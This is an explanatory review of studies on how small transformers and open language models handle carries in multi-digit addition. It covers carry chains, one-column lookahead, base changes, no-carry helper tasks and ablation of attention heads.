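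A model can cope with a smaller gap in its training data. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) describes a model trained on sums of up to three digits in which neither number had a 5 in the hundreds place. With answers written in reverse, the model correctly solved 85 percent of sums with a 5 in that place, compared with 100 percent for a model trained without the restriction. When the missing 5 was in the units place, accuracy was 66 percent. Such a model can work out how a 5 behaves from the other digits in that place and from 5s in other places, whereas a model trained only on two-digit sums has never had to add digits in the hundreds place.

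The carry flag is hard to assign to either explanation. It arises from an unseen position, since no training sum had a hundreds digit other than 0 in either number. But the model's mistake is to write a carry where a full column sum belongs, and more practice with two-digit carries would only reinforce it. This isn't a carry error in the usual sense, because the model may have computed the carry correctly.

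### The tens and units

After training with the carry probes, the models often got the top two digits right but still got at most 4.5 percent of whole answers right. When the top two digits were right, both lower digits were right only 5 to 8 percent of the time.

The order in which the model writes digits is a plausible reason. Before the probes, it had only written a tens digit after a 0 or a 1, and now it had to write one after a 6 or a 7. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* reports an experiment that replaced the first two digits of a three-digit answer with random wrong ones. A model trained in forward order then got the last digit right only 50 percent of the time. A model trained on reversed answers got it right 81 percent of the time and was never off by more than 1. So a forward-order model can depend heavily on the digits it has already written, even when the correct next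 digit doesn't depend on them.

Shintani found that training the lower digits in the context of correct upper digits was the best remedy. In a two-layer model, this gave an exact match of 0.716 on sums that carry into the thousands. Training on the lower digits alone gave 0.530, training on the upper digits alone gave 0.476, and the matched control gave 0.458. The four conditions ranked in the same order in a one-layer model.

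Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. Among answers with the top two digits right but another digit wrong, 95 to 97 percent were wrong only in the tens digit. On average, that digit was too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Adding examples designed to correct errors in both directions raised exact-match accuracy on the hardest test from 0.664 to 0.822 and beat the control in nine of ten paired seeds.

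Shintani describes this last problem as a sign error that depends on the carry, but other explanations also fit the averages. The correct tens digit averages about 6 when the column sends out no carry and about 3 when it does, so random wrong digits would also tend to be too low in the first case and too high in the second. Misjudging the carry into a passing column would have the same effect, because it turns a correct 9 into a 0, or a correct 0 into a 9. Counting how often each wrong digit appeared would help distinguish these explanations.

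Long chains can't account for much of the failure even on the hardest test. If the test's sums are a random sample of those that carry into the thousands, fewer than 1 in 100 contain a chain of length 3, the only length that two-digit training lacks. A model could get all of these wrong and still score above 0.99. Shintani's later stages therefore mostly measure how a tiny model learns to use an extra column. By then its training included examples aimed at that column, so the scores don't measure length generalization.

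The order of the stages may also be specific to this setup. All the experiments come from one author and use networks with at most two layers. The last stage used a larger model than the one-layer study of how to train the lower digits. The evidence for the carry flag comes from answers, logits and summaries of attention, as Shintani did not trace the full computation through the weights. The layout result is the most secure, because accuracy fell almost to zero even though the sums and their carries stayed the same.

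### Why a random split is an easy test

Researchers often hold out a random share of their sums for testing. To see how demanding this test is, Shintani used a baseline with only the rules for single columns. It scored 1.000 on a random split and 0 on a split that held out carry chains.

The perfect score is expected. Each pair of tens digits occurs with an incoming carry in 45 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. Even if a random split held out half of the sums, the chance that any pair would be missing all its carry cases from training is about 3 in a trillion. A lookup table built from the training half would therefore contain every rule it needs. A high score on a random split shows only that a model has learned to add numbers like those in training.

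The score of 0 needs more careful interpretation. In two-digit addition, the longest possible carry chain has length 2. The 450 sums that contain one are also the only sums in which a passing column receives a carry, so holding them all out removes the ten column rules for that case from the training data. A lookup table of column rules built from the remaining sums would get every held-out sum wrong.

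A transformer that fails on such a split might therefore be missing a column rule rather than be unable to follow a long chain. Capping the training chains at length 2 instead would keep every column rule, but with three-digit numbers it leaves only one chain length to test.

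## Changing the carries while the digit count stays fixed

Holding out carry chains is one way to change the carrying without making the numbers longer. Researchers have also used sums of several numbers, written the numbers in another base, and removed carries from the task.

### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied how open language models from 2023 and 2024 add in forward order. They propose that the models look one column to the right for a carry and no further. For 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits sum to 3, and the model has to decide whether a carry makes that 4. The proposed rule works like this:

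1. Sum the tens digits: 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Assume the smallest possible carry into the tens, 0. The total is 9, so no carry goes out.
3. Assume the largest possible carry into the tens, 1. The total is 10, so a carry of 1 goes out.
4. If both assumptions give the same carry, use it. If not, pick one of the two at random.

Here the two assumptions give different carries, so the model writes 3 as the first digit half the time. Adding the units, 7 + 5, would show which carry is correct, but the rule doesn't use them. For 147 + 293, the tens sum to 13, so both assumptions give a carry of 1 and the first digit is correct.

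With two numbers, the rule can therefore fail only when the next column is passing. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with 100 three-digit sums for each carry pattern. These are the shares of correct hundreds digits:

| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry into the tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
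| Tens generate a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens pass on a carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Almost all the errors occur where the rule predicts them, and because every sum has three digits, unseen positions can't be the cause. But the models do better than the rule, which would score about 50 percent on each of the last two rows.

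All three models must be using the units digits at least some of the time. A model that ignored them couldn't distinguish the last two kinds of sum, so however often it guessed "carry", its two scores should add up to about 100 percent. If it guessed "carry" 77 percent of the time, for example, it would get 77 percent of the first kind right and 23 percent of the second. The actual totals are 148 percent for Mistral-7B, 143 for Gemma-2-2B and 174 for Gemma-2-9B. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add a carry when unsure, which could explain its 94 percent on the first kind but not its 80 percent on the second.

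Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from a network's internal vectors, to identify digits of the answer at the moment when the model writes the hundreds digit. The probes for the units digit were right less than 24 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing, and those for the tens digit did notably better. However, the units affect the hundreds digit only through whether they produce a carry, and the probes did not test for that.

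An intervention in Gemma-2-9B gives firmer evidence that the neighbouring column matters. While the model was computing 347 + 231, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit with their activity on 347 + 482, where the tens generate a carry. Across 200 such cases, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. So the model can use a carry from the column immediately to the right. The column two places to the right may also have a weaker effect, which would fit the model's scores on passing columns.

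In forward order, an early mistake can spread to later digits. When a model starts 246 + 155 = 401 with a 3, it tends to continue with 391, not 301. When it starts 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4, it tends to write 400, so the units digit is also wrong.

Llama-3-8B made no errors on either kind of passing column, because it writes a three-digit answer as a single token, with no later digits to account for. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the tens generate a carry and the hundreds pass it to the thousands, which is the last digit of the first token. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such sums.

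If the model treated each token as one base-1000 column, this would be an easy case, because 382 + 634 is more than 999, so the column generates its own carry. The failure suggests that the model handles carries digit by digit even though it reads and writes three digits at a time.

Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79 percent of sums without carries, 67 percent with a carry directly from the hundreds, and 48 percent with the two-column chain. Its errors on sums without carries show that carrying was evidently not its only problem. The test had no sums in which the hundreds sum to 9 and no carry arrives, so it can't distinguish difficulty with the chain from a habit of never carrying after a 9.

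### Adding more than two numbers

Adding more numbers makes the next column less informative about the carry. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28. Four units digits can produce a carry of 0 to 3, so the tens column could total 28 to 31 and carry either 2 or 3. Here the units sum to 21, so the tens column totals 30 and carries 3. The one-digit rule would start the answer with 8 instead of 9 half the time.

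When k numbers are added, for k up to 10, the incoming carry is at most k − 1. It can change the outgoing carry if the column's digits add up to a number ending in one of the k − 1 highest digits, which for four numbers are 7, 8 and 9. In random sums every last digit is equally likely, so this happens in (k − 1)/10 of columns, which is 1 in 10 with two numbers, 3 in 10 with four and 9 in 10 with ten. Adding more numbers therefore increases the share of columns where an incoming carry can matter, without making the numbers longer.

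Long cascades stay rare, though. By the same reasoning, when k numbers are added, looking two columns to the right leaves the carry unsettled in only (k − 1)/100 of cases, or 3 percent with four numbers. Adding more numbers is therefore a good test of whether a model looks two columns to the right instead of one, but a poor test of whether it can follow a chain of ten carries.

Baeumel and colleagues tested sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each count. The observed scores here are for the hundreds digit, with no solved example in the prompt, and come from Baeumel and colleagues' first version, which used Gemma-7B:

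| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| 4 | 88% | 85% | 79% | 83% | 92% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| 6 | 77% | 75% | 64% | 66% | 75% |
| 7 | 72% | 70% | 51% | 36% | 71% |
| 8 | 66% | 65% | 44% | 16% | 66% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% | 30% | 12% | 61% |
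| 10 | 55% | 55% | 16% | 11% | 59% |
| 11 | 55% | 55% | 5% | 12% | 57% |

The two predictions differ because Baeumel and colleagues treat every column total as equally likely. With two numbers, a total of 9 is one of 19 possible totals, but it occurs in 10 of every 100 digit pairs. (For 11 numbers they print 54 percent, but their formula gives 55.)

They regard the rule as an upper limit on accuracy and suspect that the models fall below it when adding many numbers because they saw few such sums in training. But a model that looks only one column ahead could beat this limit by guessing the likelier carry. With four numbers, the units column produces a carry of 1 or 2 about 91 percent of the time. Adding that carry to a tens total ending in 9 will therefore almost always bring it to the next multiple of ten or beyond, while a total ending in 7 will almost never get there. A model that always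 guessed this way would get about 95 percent of hundreds digits right with four numbers and about 93 percent with ten, so short lookahead alone would hardly lower the score.

Errors in the units digit suggest a problem other than carrying. No carry enters the units column, yet Mistral-7B's accuracy on that digit fell from 95 percent when adding two numbers to 64 percent when adding four, and Gemma-7B's fell from 98 to 58 percent. Some of these errors may follow from a wrong digit earlier in the answer, as when a model writes 400 instead of 398. The rest must come from finding the digits or summing them, which gets harder with each extra number.

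Llama-3-8B fits the published prediction best when adding five or more numbers, but probably not because of the one-digit rule. It writes up to three digits per token, so it produces the hundreds and tens digits of a four-digit answer together. When adding four numbers, it got 96 percent of units digits right but only 64 percent of tens digits. The one-digit rule would get the tens digit right, because that digit needs a carry only from the units column.

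A better test would keep four addends and change only the carry. For example, changing the last number in 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 from 256 to 253 lowers the carry into the tens from 2 to 1 and the answer from 901 to 898. The tens digits still total 28, and the model still has to find four digits in each column.

Models trained from scratch also have trouble with the number of addends itself. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained transformers on sums of 2 to 10 addends with up to 10 digits each. Models that wrote the answer directly scored near zero outside that range. On a sum of 11 addends, one such model attended to the digits of all 11 at once.

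Cho and colleagues then had the models write a running total after each number, with the units digit first. For 57 + 48 + 96, the totals are 57, 105 and 201. Each step adds only two numbers, so no carry exceeds 1. Models with no position encoding or with FIRE still failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. To succeed, the models also needed position vectors that marked which number each digit belonged to and its place within that number. With those, a two-layer network got at least 90 percent exact match for every combination up to 30 numbers of 30 digits.

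### Writing the same integers in another base

When you add two numbers in base b, one column in b is passing on average. A larger base makes carry chains rarer but can't eliminate them. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) uses a task in which the right base does eliminate them.

The task is one step of the Collatz sequence, which takes an integer n to n/2 if n is even and to 3n + 1 if n is odd. In any even base, each digit of n/2 depends on only two neighbouring digits of n, so long carries arise only when n is odd. To compute 3n + 1, you start with a carry of 1. At each digit d with incoming carry c, you calculate 3d + c, write the remainder after dividing by the base, and carry the quotient.

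Take the odd numbers 173 and 169, which differ only in their last digit in both base 6 and base 8:

| | 173 | 3 × 173 + 1 = 520 | 169 | 3 × 169 + 1 = 508 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base 6** | 445 | 2224 | 441 | 2204 |
| **Base 8** | 255 | 1010 | 251 | 774 |

Changing the last digit of the input changes one digit of the answer in base 6 and all of them in base 8. In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 are *carry-sensitive*, meaning that their outgoing carry depends on the incoming one. A 5 triples to 15 and sends out 1 with no incoming carry, but an incoming 1 raises the total to 16, which sends out 2. These digits act like passing columns. Base 6 has no carry-sensitive digits, because in any base divisible by 3 the outgoing carry depends only on the digit.

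Gomezjurado Gonzalez summarizes this in a *carry measure*:

η(b) = the largest value of TV(P_c, P_c′) over all pairs of incoming carries c and c′

P_c is the distribution of the outgoing carry when the incoming carry is c and the digit is random. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In base 8, an incoming carry of 0 produces outgoing carries of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. For an incoming carry of 2, the probabilities are 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8. The distance between these distributions is 1/8, the largest for any pair of incoming carries. This maximum is 0 for bases divisible by 3 and 1/b for every other base b in the study. For two-number addition in decimal, it is 0.1, which is the share of passing columns.

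The main models had six encoder and six decoder layers and wrote the answer with the largest place first. Their training and test integers all came from the range 1 to 200,000. For each base, Gomezjurado Gonzalez measured how many different training integers a model needed to reach 90 percent exact match on unseen integers within 30,000 training steps. She also repeated the experiment with 5n + 1, for which the measure is 0 in bases divisible by 5. Each pair of figures comes from two random seeds:

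| Base | Digits in 200,000 | Measure for 3n + 1 | Integers needed for 3n + 1 | Measure for 5n + 1 | Integers needed for 5n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1/2 | 7,451 and 7,207 | – | – |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 417 and 402 | above 0 | 10,623 and 9,356 |
| 8 | 6 | 1/8 | 5,934 and 6,523 | above 0 | 11,023 and 10,511 |
| 10 | 6 | – | – | 0 | 458 and 474 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 1,764 and 1,638 | above 0 | 8,165 and 7,648 |
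| 16 | 5 | 1/16 | 5,115 and 5,812 | above 0 | 7,393 and 7,725 |
| 20 | 5 | – | – | 0 | 1,989 and 1,996 |
| 24 | 4 | 0 | 2,047 and 2,003 | – | – |

The number of integers needed follows the carry measure, not input length. Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez chose three comparisons to separate the two: base 6 against 8, 6 against 16, and 12 against 16. Base 6 needed far fewer integers than bases 8 and 16, even though its inputs are longer. The number 200,000 has five digits in both base 12 and base 16, yet base 16 needed about three times as many integers. Across the six bases tested on 3n + 1, the number of integers needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the carry measure and 0.32 with input length.

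Switching to 5n + 1 gives an even tighter comparison, because the inputs in any one base have the same digits as before. The number of integers needed in base 6 rose 24-fold, from about 400 to about 10,000. Some of that rise could come from the larger multiplier, but the number needed in base 8, which has carry-sensitive digits in both tasks, less than doubled.

Models with slightly too little training data also made the kind of errors that long carries would cause. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd inputs fell as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew, while accuracy on even inputs was nearly perfect. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had not planned this analysis. Long runs are rare, as long chains are in ordinary addition, so the models may have failed on them because the training data contained so few. The base-8 training set just below the threshold had 4,000 integers, of which only about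 four would be odd numbers with a run of five or more.

A second task, dividing by 3 and dropping the remainder, complicates the explanation. Long division passes remainders from the largest place down, the order in which the model writes. As in reversed addition, the model can work out each remainder from the current digit and the answer digit it just wrote. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had therefore expected the base to make no difference. But the model needed about 430 to 530 integers to learn the task in bases 6 and 12, and about 2,400 to 3,700 in the four bases not divisible by 3. So a dependence between neighbouring digits makes a task harder to learn even when the model never has to look ahead.

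The carry measure doesn't explain all the results. It is 0 for bases 6, 12 and 24, yet base 6 needed only about a quarter as many integers as base 12 for 3n + 1, which is also the opposite of what input length would predict. In division, the bases with a positive measure ranked in the reverse of the order it predicts. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that both patterns follow the number of digit symbols, since a small training set has more combinations to cover in a larger base. She presents this only as an observation for later work.

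These results show how much data a model needs to learn a task, not whether it can extrapolate, because the test integers came from the same range as the training integers. With 64,000 training integers, the networks reached at least 99.9 percent on 3n + 1 in every base tested. Carry-sensitive digits slowed learning but did not limit what the networks could learn.

### Removing the carries

The helper tasks that Cai and colleagues trained alongside addition split a sum into two parts. The no-carry answer gives the last digit of each column's sum, and the carry-only answer has a 1 wherever a carry enters a column and a 0 elsewhere. Their models wrote the units digit first, but here is the split in ordinary order for the earlier matched pair:

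| | 163247 + 521755 | 163247 + 521751 |
|---|---|---|
| **No-carry** | 684992 | 684998 |
| **Carry-only** | 001110 | 000000 |
| **Full sum** | 685002 | 684998 |

Adding the first two rows digit by digit, again ignoring carries, gives the full sum. Changing the last digit of the second number changes one digit of the no-carry answer but three digits of the carry-only answer, because the carry passes through two columns.

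The no-carry task isolates alignment. Each answer digit depends only on the two input digits in its column, so a model that fails only on longer numbers has failed to find those digits, keep its place in the answer or stop at the right point. The carry-only task tests alignment as well as carrying, because a model must still find both digits of a column to determine whether the column generates, passes or absorbs a carry. If a model succeeds on the no-carry task but fails on the carry-only task at the same length, carrying is probably the cause. If it fails on both, the carry-only result adds little.

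Writing the units digit first also makes the carry-only task easier than it looks, because the model can work out each carry from what it has just written, as in reversed addition. Success would therefore not show that the model can find a distant column that generated a carry.

Cai and colleagues state that each task fails on longer inputs when a model trains on it alone, but they give detailed results only for addition, not for the two helper tasks. If the no-carry task also fails when trained alone, carries can't be the only obstacle for these models, which use rotary encoding. By contrast, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that an encoder with relative positions had no difficulty with longer numbers once they removed the carries. The remaining obstacle may therefore depend on the position encoding.

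With both helper tasks, the best runs extended addition from 16 digits to about 32, the helpers' length. Cai and colleagues also tried each helper alone. Each did worse than the pair, but the no-carry task helped more than the carry-only task. Practice at matching digits was therefore more useful than practice at carrying, but did not fully replace it. The carry-only task also requires matching digits, so its weaker result is a little surprising. Perhaps the model learns less about exact digit values from answers that contain only 0s and 1s.

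Cai and colleagues varied the maximum lengths of addition and the helper tasks from 4 to 256 digits and found that skills transferred best when one maximum was at most twice the other. When the numbers in the helper tasks were much longer, the model apparently learned to use length to tell which task it was doing. Addition also stayed inaccurate beyond 32 digits, the longest numbers in any of the tasks, so the practice the helper tasks gave at new lengths did not teach the model a method that works at every length.

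### What each design controls

| Design | What stays the same | What changes besides the carries |
|---|---|---|
| More numbers in the sum | Digits in each number | Length of the text and number of digits to find in each column |
| Another base | The integers, and in some pairs of bases their digit count | Number of digit symbols and how often each appears in training |
| No carries | The numbers and their layout | The answer the model has to write |

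Increasing the number of addends is the least controlled of the three comparisons, because it makes alignment harder as well as carrying. The base comparison controls length well, especially between bases 12 and 16 or when 5n + 1 replaces 3n + 1 in the same base. But that study did not test integers longer than those in training.

The no-carry task is the easiest to use for extrapolation because its inputs look exactly like addition problems at any length. An experimenter could train one set of models on short no-carry problems and an otherwise identical set on short additions, then test both on longer numbers. The drop in no-carry accuracy would measure the loss from alignment alone, and any further loss in full addition would come from the carries. The additions would also need carry chains of chosen lengths, not just random digits.

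## How the smallest transformers carry, and where they fail

Scores on well-chosen sums can show how many lower digits a model uses to determine a carry, but not which parts of the network compute it. In a transformer with one or two layers, researchers can examine the parts directly. Each layer usually has several *heads*, attention units that run in parallel. Researchers often start with each head's *attention pattern*, a grid of how much weight each position gives to every position it can read. If a head puts nearly all its weight on the two hundreds digits just before the network writes its hundreds digit, it is probably retrieving them to be added. But the pattern doesn't show what happens to the digits afterwards. To investigate that, researchers use *ablation*: they replace one part's output with zeros, or with its average over many sums, to remove information about the current sum,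 and check which answers go wrong. A part that matters only for sums with carries probably has something to do with carrying. Ablation can mislead too, because other parts may compensate for the missing one, or may fail only because their input is unlike what they received in training.

### A window of three columns

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzes a one-layer transformer with three attention heads, trained on five-digit addition. The model wrote six-digit answers with the leading digit first, so 11111 + 22222 gave 033333. Training used fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible sums, far too few for the model to memorize the answers.

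They break addition into small tasks. *Base Add* finds the last digit of a column's sum, ignoring carries. *Make Carry 1* checks whether a column is generating, and *Make Sum 9* checks whether it is passing. *Use Carry 1* then adds a carry from a generating column immediately to the right, while *Use Sum 9* adds one that has come through a passing column.

The network did these tasks separately for each answer digit. Each digit's *loss*, which is high when the model gives the correct digit a low probability, fell at its own pace during training. Ablating the first 11 of the 18 positions had little effect. The network computed the answer at the equals sign and the next five positions, and ablating any one of these mainly caused errors in the digit it had to predict next.

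To work out the thousands digit, the three heads each read a different column:

| Column read | What the head finds | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| Hundreds | Generating, passing or neither | 3 |
| Tens | Generating or not | 2 |

Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward network has memorized the right digit for each of the 60 combinations of these results, though they did not confirm this by experiment. Ablation supports the role of the first head in the table, which reads the digit's own column. On sums without carries, removing that head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

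For a typical column, the rule is:

carry in = (next column to the right is generating) or (it is passing, and the column after it is generating)

This rule handles carry chains of length 1 and 2. It gets 45 + 55 = 100 right because the hundreds digit depends on columns no more than two places away. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the thousands digit depends on the units, three columns away, so the rule misses the carry and gives 0000. The trained network behaved similarly. Its loss was low when a carry went through one passing column and high when it went through two or more, a case Quirke and Barez call a cascade.

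Quirke and colleagues don't give an accuracy figure for cascades, but their 2024 follow-up with Clement Neo allows a rough estimate. It reports that a one-layer network made 12,621 errors per million sums, an accuracy of 98.7 percent. Among random five-digit sums, 1.35 percent contain a chain of length 3 or more. A network that failed on all of these and nothing else would make 13,500 errors per million, close to the actual count. If the test sums were random and every error was on a cascade, the network got only about 7 percent of cascades right.

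One example from the follow-up fits the rule less well. The correct answer to 555 + 446 is 1001, but the one-layer model gives 0901, whereas the rule would give 0001. The 9 means the carry from the units did not get through even one passing column. A network that always failed this way would get every sum with a chain of length 2 or more wrong, or 17 percent of random five-digit sums, so the one-layer model can't usually work this way.

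The loss figures from 2023 are also a little puzzling. At the end of training, the tens digit had by far the highest loss, 0.046, although it can only receive a carry directly from the units. The loss for the leading digit, which can depend on the longest chains, was below 0.001. Each training batch had only 64 sums, so figures from the last few batches could easily have missed most kinds of cascade, which makes the count over a million sums better evidence.

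### More cascades, more heads or more layers

A shortage of cascades in the training data does not explain this failure well. Quirke and Barez had already made cascades more common than they would be by chance. When Quirke and colleagues increased the share of cascades in a one-layer network's training data, the network learned faster but its final loss did not fall. By contrast, adding long chains clearly helped the six-layer transformers trained by Zhou and colleagues and by Sabbaghi and colleagues, so more examples seem to help only if the network can use them.

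Extra heads could in principle let a one-layer network read more columns, but Quirke and colleagues found that using four or five heads did not improve loss either. The attention patterns from 2023 suggest why. When Quirke and Barez trained a network with four heads, two heads read the same columns, apparently sharing one task, so the network still read only three columns at a time.

Quirke and colleagues also replaced the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the network more positions to work in before it had to write the first digit, but this made no difference. In a one-layer network, attention can read only the original tokens, so the network can't build on anything it works out at the extra positions.

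A second layer removes that restriction, because the first layer can add the two digits in each column and the second can then search the results for a carry. But two layers with two heads each still didn't reduce the loss much. The smallest design that did had two layers with three heads each. After 20,000 training batches, its loss was 0.0000027, compared with 0.0083 for one layer with three heads.

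One layer might still be able to handle a cascade, even though the one-layer models in these experiments failed to. A head could weight each digit by its place value, so that the columns to the right formed a single number, and the feed-forward network could check whether that number was large enough to produce a carry. For the leading digit of a five-digit sum, the network would have to distinguish a total of 99,999 from 100,000. That requires very precise weights, which training evidently didn't produce.

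The test sums had the same number of digits as the training sums, and the training data included plenty of carry cascades, so neither sequence length nor carry-chain depth explains this failure. An experimenter should check that a model can handle familiar chains at five digits before blaming a failure at 10 digits on new positions or longer chains.

### Two layers that divide the work

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a clearer division of labour in two-layer encoders, which produce all the answer digits at once. Kruthoff trained the encoders on 30 percent of the 500,500 three-digit sums with a total below 1000, and all six runs reached perfect accuracy.

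In 236 + 168 = 404, the units generate a carry and the tens pass it on. The first layer's attention brought together the two digits in each column, which here sum to 3, 9 and 14. Kruthoff examined the network's internal vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. After the first layer, the vectors formed separate groups for sums below 10 and sums of 10 or more, with sums of exactly 9 set somewhat apart. The second layer's attention then moved information from each column to the answer position on its left, and the vectors regrouped according to whether that digit needed a carry. The last feed-forward network added the carried 1.

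Ablation supports this account. In each network, one head in the second layer mattered more than the other for deciding where carries belonged, and Kruthoff calls it the *decision head*. The table gives the share of correct hundreds and tens digits after removing either this head or the last feed-forward network, averaged over the six runs:

| Carries in the sum | Hundreds, no decision head | Tens, no decision head | Hundreds, no feed-forward | Tens, no feed-forward |
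|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 31% | 90% | 95% |
| Into the hundreds only | 100% | 49% | 14% | 99% |
| Into the tens only | 58% | 100% | 89% | 10% |
| Into both, tens generating | 100% | 100% | 14% | 1% |
| Into both, tens passing | 100% | 100% | 12% | 0% |

Without the decision head, the transformer still added every needed carry, but it often added carries where none belonged. Without the last feed-forward network, it usually left carries out. Almost all the wrong digits were off by 1, so a typical answer to 236 + 168 would be 394. In one transformer, Kruthoff traced the carrying to about 86 of the 128 neurons in the last feed-forward network. Removing only those neurons made every digit that needed a carry added to it wrong and left the other digits correct.

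The effect of removing the decision head differed a lot between runs, and in three-layer networks no single head had that role. When Kruthoff removed the last feed-forward network from a three-layer model, the model lost most carries but still got the tens digit right 99 percent of the time when the tens were passing on a carry. Some other part of the network must have handled that case.

One-layer encoders never reached perfect accuracy on three-digit addition. Partway through training, their attention suddenly began to line up the matching digits, and accuracy jumped. Kruthoff calls this a phase transition, and it could happen at different times in different heads. But the internal vectors never separated the digits that needed a carry from those that did not, so the networks had learned to find the right digits without learning a clean way to carry. In the two-layer networks, attention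 lined up the digits very early in training.

None of these three-digit sums can test a cascade, because the total stays below 1000 and a carry can pass through at most one column, the tens. The sums without carries include those where the tens add up to 9 and no carry arrives from the units, but Kruthoff did not score these separately. A network that always carried when a column added up to 9 would get them wrong. The intact networks' perfect overall scores show that they didn't do this.

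Kruthoff did include longer chains in a four-digit experiment, where one of the 13 groups of sums had two passing columns in a row. The network reached perfect accuracy and showed the same division of labour, but Kruthoff gives no separate score for that group. The group makes up about 0.4 percent of the sums, so if the overall accuracy was rounded to the nearest percent, the network could have failed every sum in the group and still been reported as perfect.

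### Priming with a few longer sums

Kruthoff then tested whether networks trained on three-digit sums could add six-digit numbers. Leading zeros kept the number of input positions the same in training and testing. One network got about 20 percent of six-digit sums right halfway through training but only 2 percent by the end, even though it kept improving on three-digit sums.

The attention patterns suggest that alignment is the main problem. Halfway through training, the network still matched up digits in all six columns, although it separated carry-generating columns from the rest less cleanly in the top three. With further training, attention to those new columns deteriorated. Carry chains can't explain much of the failure, since only 1 or 2 percent of six-digit sums contain a chain longer than the three-digit training sums allowed.

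*Priming* means adding a few long examples to a training set of short ones. When Kruthoff added 100 random six-digit sums to 150,150 three-digit sums, accuracy on six-digit sums rose to 93 percent. The primed network's attention lined up clearly across all six columns, and its internal vectors again separated digits that needed a carry from those that did not. However, removing the last feed-forward network now mostly damaged digits that needed no carry, whereas before it had simply deleted the carries. An attention head in the first layer had also become important for carrying in the top three columns.

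A related test suggests that the network already had most of what it needed to add six-digit numbers. Kruthoff took the unprimed network from halfway through training and trained it briefly on 500 six-digit sums. It then got 94 percent of six-digit sums and 97 percent of three-digit sums right, although the overall size of its weights had changed by only 0.2 percent.

Priming worked much less well in decoder-only networks, which write one digit at a time. Even with 500 six-digit examples, they reached only 59 percent accuracy at six digits and got worse at three digits. Because priming adds six-digit examples to the training data, the scores measure how few examples a network needs rather than whether it can extrapolate to an unseen length.

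The primed scores are weak evidence about cascades, because only one or two of 100 random six-digit sums should have a chain of length 3 or more. Failing on every such chain would lower the test score by at most about 2 points. Kruthoff sorted the six-digit sums into 89 carry patterns and plotted attention for five of them, but did not report accuracy for each pattern.

### What a three-column window predicts for longer numbers

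A network that checks only the next two columns will fail on chains of length 3 or more, regardless of how long the numbers are. Training on longer numbers does not necessarily make a network check more columns. When Quirke and Barez trained new one-layer networks on 10-digit and 15-digit sums, the attention patterns were again three columns wide. The same algorithm also appeared in a second five-digit network with different starting weights, a different training method and a slightly different answer format.

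On random sums, this fixed limit would look like a problem with length. If the network made no other mistakes, its score would fall from about 99 percent at 5 digits to 64 percent at 100, only because longer sums are more likely to contain such a chain. Its score would be zero at every length on sums built to contain one, and perfect on sums built without any.

Unseen positions would instead lower accuracy on sums of almost every kind. This happened on six-digit sums in the network that Kruthoff trained without priming, because its attention no longer matched up the digits. A network can have both problems, in which case fixing the alignment would reveal the errors caused by the limited window.

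## How accurate small transformers resolve a cascade

The one-layer network that Quirke and Barez examined could not follow a carry through several passing columns, but similar networks with a second layer can. Quirke and colleagues worked out much of how they do it in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. The current version covers 46 models, all with two to four layers except a one-layer baseline, that add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Twenty-nine made fewer than 10 errors per million problems (13 that add, 2 that subtract and 14 that do both).

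### Training on rare carries

Each digit is a separate token, and the models write the most significant digit first. A typical training run used a few million problems, with 64 new ones in every batch.

Quirke and colleagues enriched 60 percent of the training examples with long carry chains and other rare cases. A carry chain of length 10 has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1⁹ in a random ten-digit sum, or about 4.5 in 10 billion. Their published figure for the deepest cascades, about 3 in 10,000, is far too high. It equals 0.45¹⁰, the probability that all ten columns generate carries, as in 9999999999 + 9999999999, where no column passes along a carry from another. Five million random sums would have only about a 1 in 440 chance of containing a chain of length 10, so the case for enrichment is much stronger than the published figure suggests.

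The addition models made fewer than 10 errors per million at up to 13 digits. The 14-digit model made 199 per million and the 15-digit model made 10. Since the 15-digit model did better, the 14-digit result may have more to do with that training run than with any limit on length.

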